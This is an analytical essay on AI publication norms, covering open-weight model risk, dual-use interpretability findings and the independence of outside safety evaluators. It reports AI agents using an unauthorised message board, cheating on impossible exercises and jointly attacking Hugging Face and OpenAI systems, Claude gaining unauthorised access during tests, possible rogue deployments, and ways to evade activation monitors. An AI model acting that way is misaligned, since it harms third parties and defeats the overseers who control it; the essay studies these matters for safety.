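The gpt-oss study supports another of their claims, that a particular release can add little risk. That result doesn't apply to models that set new records among open-weight models. Kimi K3 scored only eight points more than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and neither could run code of the attacker's choosing. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the same benchmark the following month. Comparing each model only with the last open one could make every release look like a small advance, even though open models went from no complete attacks to dozens in about two months.

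The gpt-oss results are good evidence that developers should test altered versions of a model as well as the one they plan to release. The model's score on one biology test rose from zero to above that of experts once it stopped refusing. There is less evidence that withholding weights reduces harm overall. To find out, researchers would have to measure how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes for a withheld model, and how many opportunists a free one attracts.

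The recent comparisons also cover only general ability and hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so these results can't show how much the open models of 2026 would help a novice make a biological weapon.

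## What publishing interpretability findings has led to

Unlike published weights, which give people a finished model, an interpretability paper gives them only an explanation or a tool that someone still has to apply, for good or harm. As far as the public record shows, few people have used such papers to build stronger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, described the historical effect on capabilities as small and named a few exceptions. The best documented of these began with the discovery of induction heads.

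### Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena designs

An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets the model copy information from earlier words. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published an analysis of heads that continue repeated patterns. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) explains that this mechanism needs two heads. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The first head copies information from each word to the next, so the model's record of "Lovelace" includes the fact that it followed "Ada". The second, the induction head, finds the word that followed "Ada" and makes the model more likely to write "Lovelace" next.

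Attention takes a lot of computation because the model compares every word with every earlier one. If a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. State-space models instead update a running summary of fixed size, so the computation they need grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 they were worse than transformers at predicting language, and it wasn't clear whether this was because of their design or because companies had spent more on tuning transformers.

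Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the problem with two small tests. They chose these because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such skills account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. In the induction-head test, a model reads a string of symbols and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". S4D and Gated State Spaces, two existing state-space designs, did poorly (scores are percentages):

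| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The researchers concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare symbols across the string. They built H3 to do both. Its central formula is

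Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three versions of the input, the two SSMs are state-space layers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With the string above, it can work like this:

1. The shift layer holds the most recent symbols in order, so when the model reaches "2" it still has "a" available.
2. The first multiplication acts as a gate. It lets "2" through because "a" came just before it.
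3. The diagonal layer stores "2" for the rest of the string.
4. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication detects the match and releases "2" as the answer.

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. H3 scored 21.0, close to a transformer's 20.6 and much better than the older designs' 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer. However, Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage seems to have come from mixing the two kinds of layer rather than from H3 itself.

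Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, made the tests harder, for example by using more symbols, and used them to decide which properties of attention to copy. They wanted a layer whose processing depends on its input, whose parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the text, and in which any word can affect any later one. Hyena alternates memory and multiplication as H3 does, but the designer can choose the number of rounds, and H3 is equivalent to Hyena with two rounds. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, its core operation ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention.

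Other designs soon overtook H3 and Hyena. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap with attention, but reports that models that select what to remember based on the input replaced its approach about a year later. The best known of these is Mamba. H3 and Hyena had stopped improving by the tenth round of training in an induction-head test reported in *Mamba* (2023).

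The tests have stayed in use longer than the designs. Researchers used a version of associative recall to assess DeltaNet in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), and another to assess a new design in *Muir* (2026) this November. Attention has also stayed in use, and IBM and others now release hybrids that combine it with layers that need less computation, much as Fu and colleagues did. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in such hybrids, standard attention still retrieves the earlier information, while the other layers help determine what it searches for.

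The induction-head paper therefore helped people build better models, but only modestly. It gave designers a good reason to think that a simple, measurable skill mattered for language. They might have reached that conclusion without it, since Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to an older source, and anyone testing state-space models could have noticed their poor recall. H3 and Hyena also mainly reduced the computation needed to process long texts, and Fu and colleagues' largest model had only 2.7 billion parameters.

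*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, lists many cases in which interpretability improved models. They include the language model architecture H3 and a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers, which its inventors used to find a record-setting classifier. Potts found it harder to name a success in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining the model's internals.

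### Training a model on its own internal signals

The designers of H3 studied one kind of model and built another. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use information from inside a model while training that same model, which it calls intentional design. It announced the plan in February 2026 along with $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

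Goodfire's first large example was an attempt to reduce hallucinations in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label which claims in Gemma's answers were false. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the attempt, and training rewarded high scores. Scoring an attempt with probes cost about 90 times less than scoring it with Gemini.

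The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Much of that reduction came from monitoring the model in use. Probes kept checking the model's answers after training, and the system generated 32 possible corrections each time and picked the best. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections.

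This revived the old objection to training a model against a lie detector. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose the ability to see what a model was doing when they most needed it. Byrnes thinks both are right about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough that no thought can escape detection. Byrnes sees more hope for a system that, like the human brain, stores beliefs and desires separately, because the training signal could then change the desires without directly changing the beliefs that the detector reads.

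The objection matters most to people who hope to use interpretability as a final check. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared this check to a brain scan that would reveal whether a finished model tends to deceive people or seek power. A clean result is less reassuring if developers have already used the same interpretability tools in training.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that naive versions fail in this way. In its hallucination work, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by rearranging its own activations. A probe could still detect hallucinations in the model after billions of tokens of training. Goodfire also suggests training with fast tools and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing, but admits that this idea is still hypothetical and that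 both sets of tools might share a blind spot. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one critic agreed that Goodfire's method looked different from the classic mistake but didn't know whether the difference was enough.

Hallucinations are also a fairly easy test, because Gemini could check claims against the web. The researchers could therefore tell whether the model had become more accurate or had only learned to evade the probes. There may be no equivalent way to check whether a model has stopped deceiving people.

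Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended the research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. Nanda didn't know whether leading companies should ever use such methods, but thought they could help where good behaviour is hard to specify from outside, such as ensuring that a model acts well for the right reasons. Nanda worried more about repeatedly retraining a probe as the model changes, which might eventually leave nothing for any probe to find. Nanda also questioned how much there was to lose, since no existing lie detector for models seemed trustworthy.

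Nanda expected leading companies to hold off, because altering their training systems would be a lot of trouble. A commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most. Another feared that companies would adopt anything useful until someone proved that it taught models to hide their thoughts, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that if Goodfire didn't look for this problem, other researchers easily could. That depends on Goodfire publishing its methods, and in this case Goodfire also used a model that anyone can download. Publication may spread a harmful training method, but it also lets outsiders find out whether the method is harmful before a large company relies on it.

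### Turning findings against safeguards

People have used published findings about refusal to strip safeguards from open-weight models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) described ACC++, a method for tracing the circuit, or chain of components, that leads a model to a particular answer. They acknowledged that someone might use such findings to locate and alter the parts of a model that keep it safe. But they argued that simpler attacks, which fine-tune a model or edit its weights, already account for most of this threat, and that their method adds little to it. The method also doesn't enable new attacks on closed models, because it requires access to the weights.

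This is a marginal-risk argument, and it is convincing for removing refusals, because fine-tuning can already remove them without a detailed circuit diagram. It is weaker as a defence of interpretability research in general, because some of the simpler edits probably drew on earlier interpretability papers. If so, each new paper adds little risk partly because earlier papers had already raised it so much. The attacks of Zou and colleagues also showed that closed models are not entirely protected.

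Some attacks need more precision than crude fine-tuning offers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in November, discusses methods that change individual facts in a model. A propagandist could insert a falsehood with the same methods a developer could use to correct an error. Early versions noticeably damaged a model's other abilities, which might have revealed the tampering. Newer ones do much less damage, so someone could more easily share an altered model that seems normal.

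Barez and colleagues also discuss monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of danger. They warn that if the patterns a monitor relies on become public, attackers can look for requests that don't trigger it. The survey's examples of these risks are hypothetical. It recommends using several unrelated safeguards and testing them against attackers who know exactly how they work. A monitor that fails such a test needs improving even if its details never become public.

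The survey also raises the possibility that capable AI models could learn from published methods how to make their own activity harder to interpret, for instance by spreading a computation across many components. The researchers compare this to models recognising when someone is testing them. They don't report that any model has hidden its activity in this way.

### Open tools and independent checks

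A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized Claude model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

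Interpretability research can cost more than a university group can afford. Barez and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder, a type of network used in interpretability, for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Google DeepMind spared other researchers some of this expense in 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family. Gemma Scope included some transcoders, which approximate the computation inside a layer and not just its output, and Gemma Scope 2 provided them for more models.

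In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for circuit tracing. The tools use transcoders to build a simplified replacement for a model, then draw a graph of the features that led to an answer. Users can change a feature and see whether the answer changes. The tools work on open-weight models, including Gemma 2, but nobody outside Anthropic can use them on Claude.

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's weights, but they can look in open models for the circuits Anthropic reports. In one of the best-known circuits, Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activates a feature for Texas and combines it with "capital" to reach Austin. Franco and colleagues traced nearly the same question in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In their account, an attention head picks up geographic associations at the word "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the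 sentence. They identified the specific heads involved, which Anthropic's method had not done, but they don't describe a separate step for Texas.

That doesn't refute Anthropic's claim. The models differ, and ACC++ doesn't trace what leads some layers to produce their signals, so a Texas step could be hidden there. Anthropic studied a replacement model, and Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement can reach the right answer by a different route from the original. Someone with access to Claude's weights would have to run further experiments on Claude itself to settle the question.

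Findings from open models are a poor substitute for findings from closed ones, because two models can do the same task in different ways. Franco and colleagues gave several models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". GPT-2's circuit for this task depended strongly on the order of the names, while the circuit in Pythia, a model of similar size, depended more on the wording of the sentence. The researchers found a short, reliable description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in the much larger Gemma model.

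These comparisons did not use Gemma Scope or Anthropic's tools, since ACC++ works directly on the original model, but they did depend on the weights being public. Tracing a sentence in Gemma took about a minute on one specialised chip, so it is practical for other researchers to repeat the work.

Repetition matters because good explanations often turn out to be incomplete. The survey's example is small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation in 2023, Stander and colleagues found it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both had missed something. Private research might have stopped at the first explanation. Treating an incomplete explanation as complete could be a serious safety mistake. Barez and colleagues imagine a company that examines 30% of a model's computations,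 finds no sign of deception and wrongly concludes that the model is honest. They want researchers to state how much they examined.

### Which findings are risky to publish

Barez and colleagues argue that the possible misuse of interpretability research does not justify restricting it. They say that openness lets others repeat the work and find hidden failures, and that people should address the dangers by deploying and evaluating the methods carefully. But they also tell researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes to withhold them. When a finding concerns a failure in a deployed model, they want the researcher to work with the developer on a fix before releasing the details.

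These positions are compatible if the caution applies to specific weaknesses and the openness to general knowledge. An explanation of how a small model completes a sentence is almost no help to an attacker, and neither is a general tool for tracing circuits. But a list of the internal patterns that a company's monitor detects describes a safeguard in current use. Coordinated disclosure works reasonably well for a closed model, since the company can change the monitor before the researcher publishes. Old copies of an open-weight model stay in use, but the researcher can still publish the general result and leave out the details that would help an attacker.

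The risk that interpretability findings will help developers build more capable models is harder to judge. H3 is among the clearest public examples, and its effect was small. However, some cases are probably missing from the public record, because a company that used interpretability to train a better model would have little reason to announce it, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. Sharkey and colleagues list reducing the harms of interpretability research among the field's open problems.

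Under Hobbhahn and Chan's differential publishing, a basic insight would still rank as riskier than another example of a known mechanism, and the H3 case fits that ranking. But the designers of H3 mostly needed to know which skill to test, and they could have learned that from a summary. If an insight could make models much more powerful, skilled engineers could still use it even if the paper left out the code. The researcher would have to withhold the idea, and would then lose the outside criticism that might have shown it to be wrong.

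Methods for training on internal signals deserve particular care because they could make the tools people need for checking models less reliable. Goodfire's paper is fairly safe to publish in this respect, since the researchers tested the result against outside facts and the probe kept working. A paper that reported better behaviour without checking whether other detectors still worked would be more dangerous, because a company could copy the method without noticing that its detectors had become less reliable.

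## Who decides what is published about a model's safety tests

Researchers who study an open-weight model can publish whatever they find without its developer's permission. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased model, or see how a company uses AI internally, need the company's permission. Unlike researchers who report flaws uninvited, they usually work under an agreement, and its terms affect how much the public learns about the most capable models.

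### Three reasons to withhold results

Some test results could help people misuse a model. A list of which jailbreaks work best on which model would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. Details of weaknesses in a company's defences could also help attackers. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that assesses risks from advanced AI, announced new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. A complete public description of them would help anyone trying to evade that system.

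Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may be trained on the questions and answer them from memory. Or a company could prepare for questions it has seen an evaluator use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy, as model owners do, because without it people can't fully trust the results.

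Finally, results can reveal trade secrets. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model might learn how the company trained it, how it reasons or how quickly the company's next model is improving.

The reasons for withholding details of safety tests stop applying at different times. Testers can publish their questions once they retire a test, and a trade secret loses its value when competitors catch up, but information that helps someone make a weapon may stay dangerous for decades. Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for outsiders to dispute, since only the company knows what its competitors would gain.

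### Public totals and restricted details

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried to limit misuse and protect their test while giving other researchers enough information to judge it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Rewording the requests with known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

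| | Published | Kept for approved reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | An overall grade and the loss of safety under attack | Results for each kind of harm and each kind of attack |
| Results across all eight models | Averages for each kind of harm and attack | The full record of prompts and answers |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific techniques, reworded prompts and code |
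| Scoring | The rules and measured error rates | The AI judges, their instructions and thresholds |

The MLCommons team treated every publication as irreversible and considered the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models, because a lack of specialised knowledge stops most attackers. But it expects to publish results for each model on child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to abuse.

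MLCommons will have to make its sensitive results more accurate before it publishes them. It has decided to publish them only with margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests, a sample of 24 independent requests has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even if the AI judge assessing the answers never makes a mistake. MLCommons' judges do make mistakes, and more often than it wants. Publishing a ranking based on such results could mislead customers as well as help attackers.

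The compromise depends on someone using the restricted access. So far one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed the attack code, which is useful but is not an outside review.

MLCommons could make these decisions itself because the weights were already public. Under its policy, a developer could decline publication only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did. METR has likewise tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without involving the developers. It can't do that with a model that exists only on a company's servers.

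### METR's agreement with four companies

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements that gave METR no right to tell anyone outside the AI companies what it had found. In August 2025, METR published its own report on GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and wrote that none affected the conclusions.

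METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was based on much more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it thought they could not have made one very hard to stop.

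METR sent the four companies a draft of the report a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

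A company could also leave silently at any point before approving any of its private information for the report. This probably made companies more willing to try the process, but it could make the results misleading. Suppose six companies join an assessment and the two with the worst results leave. The public would read about the other four and have no reason to suspect anything was missing. There is no public evidence that this happened in the pilot, but the terms would have allowed a company to keep its departure secret.

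METR also acknowledged holding back to protect its relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, since a customer or regulator might particularly want to know which company was most careful.

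### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 tested whether outsiders could investigate a real failure. OpenAI was running its models on hacking exercises when agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given exercises that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for ways to cheat.

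OpenAI influenced the scope of the report. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the behaviour. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also left out events after 13 July, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Such limits can prevent an evaluator from asking an important question, even if it has complete editorial control over its answers.

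The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They already had some of these. The investigators used the extra data to correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

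OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. Readers can still follow what happened, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence of what an agent was trying to do, because the agent's exact wording can matter. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

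In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for its openness, but readers can't tell which passages this concern changed.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had brought in other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A commenter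 on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to be given, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

Even a restricted review can lead a company to check its own records more carefully. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while preparing transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

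### Promises of independence and private negotiations

These incidents led the companies to promise more outside scrutiny. In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Both companies planned to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and can see non-public information.

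More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations set out what they thought this would require in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
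- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

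The signatories accepted redactions only if they were temporary and protected intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Most companies could probably accept that list, partly because intellectual property is a broad category. For example, a detail about how a model reasons might be a valuable trade secret and also the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

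AI companies and evaluators remained far apart in early October. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Under one proposal, company staff would have watched embedded teams as they worked. Another would have stopped evaluators from working at two companies at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

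Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

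Anthropic is understandably more careful with firms it doesn't know. But new firms also have the least bargaining power, and the public has had little chance to learn whether they can resist pressure. Anthropic had already announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Faculty might need Anthropic's approval to publish the first embedded evaluation.

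Having staff watch the evaluators might prevent theft, but it would also show the company which questions the evaluators were asking, and employees might be less frank if a colleague was listening. The letter's signatories asked for one-to-one conversations with staff.

### When the public cannot see the evidence

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and lets METR read more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version changed their assessment by convincing them that its monitoring was weaker than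 the public evidence suggested.

The public report alone would therefore have given readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring. METR couldn't give readers the examples, but it could tell them that the examples made the monitoring look worse. That is a good reason to have a reviewer compare the public and private versions, as METR had also done for its own *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

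Anthropic had the right to veto this critical review but published no objection to it and made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording and improved part of their method after hearing the company's comments, but kept their conclusions. In May, METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) for not adequately supporting its conclusion. These cases are evidence against the idea that METR publishes only what companies want to hear. But they can't show how often companies use a veto, because the public would not normally hear about a blocked review.

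In a larger review in November, by contrast, METR had more freedom to publish its conclusions but had to leave out much of the evidence. It spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

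Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. Many findings did depend on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates.

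Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

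That argument resembles the case for differential publishing and may well be right. A description of exactly how Anthropic had accelerated its research would be useful to every competitor. But the same redactions also protected Anthropic's business as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Both motives are reasons to hide the same information, so outsiders can't work out which one mattered more and can only decide how much to trust METR.

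### Who pays and employs the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments and relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one company. It does accept free use of their models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of credits to analyse evidence during the OpenAI investigation. Such work would be expensive without a company's help.

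Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and staff who move between the two. The paper's examples include Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

METR's May report was among the first to use AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be negotiating for a well-paid job at the company while deciding how harshly to describe its safety record. The standard also can't stop a company from influencing a current report by controlling access to the next model.

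Bak-Coleman concludes that such evaluations are "clearly captured", which is stronger than this evidence supports. A connection gives someone a reason to be lenient but doesn't prove that they were, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic count against Bak-Coleman's conclusion. But METR has also acknowledged that concern for its relationships affected what it wrote. Access is also harder to regulate than pay, because a company that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time without suing or complaining.

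### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators or give evaluators a right to publish.

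Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a full report on their most capable models and normally have independent evaluators test them. The public may see much less, since companies need to publish a summary only if it helps people assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

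The code also covers independent evaluators who study a model after its release. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. A company can't use that procedure to block publication permanently. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days, though it can ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk. Companies also shouldn't train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, because that would spoil the tests.

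The United States has no comparable federal rule. In late September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no rules for the external reviews, so each company can negotiate its own.

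The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would see the largest developers' unredacted records, but that access wouldn't necessarily determine how much the verifiers could tell the public. Any federal law might also replace state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's draft bill partly because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Approval, redaction or an arbiter

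Companies and evaluators could settle their disagreements over publication in several ways:

| Rule | Who has the final say | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approval | The company | Whatever the company accepts | A critical report may never appear |
| Redaction with notice | The evaluator decides on conclusions, and the company on confidential details | The conclusions, and whether important evidence is missing | Readers may have to take the conclusions on trust |
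| Neutral arbiter | A third party decides disputed passages | Any evidence the arbiter considers safe and fair to publish | Both sides have to trust the arbiter, and someone has to pay for it |

Letting a company decide whether a safety report is published is easiest to defend when the report is meant as private advice. A company might be more willing to show an evaluator an embarrassing problem if it knows the report will stay confidential, and it may then fix the problem sooner. But the company shouldn't present a report it could have blocked as proof that its models are safe. Even if it changed nothing in that report, readers can't tell how many others it stopped.

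Redaction with notice gives readers much more information, and a company that removes a lot may look as if it is hiding something. The rule would work better if the notice covered every redaction instead of only those the evaluator considers important. Each redaction could carry a short label, such as "trade secret" or "could help attackers", and a date for reviewing it. Readers could then see whether a company was using public safety to justify cuts that mostly protected its business. The agreement should also require evaluators to disclose the questions they couldn't ask and any company that withdrew partway through.

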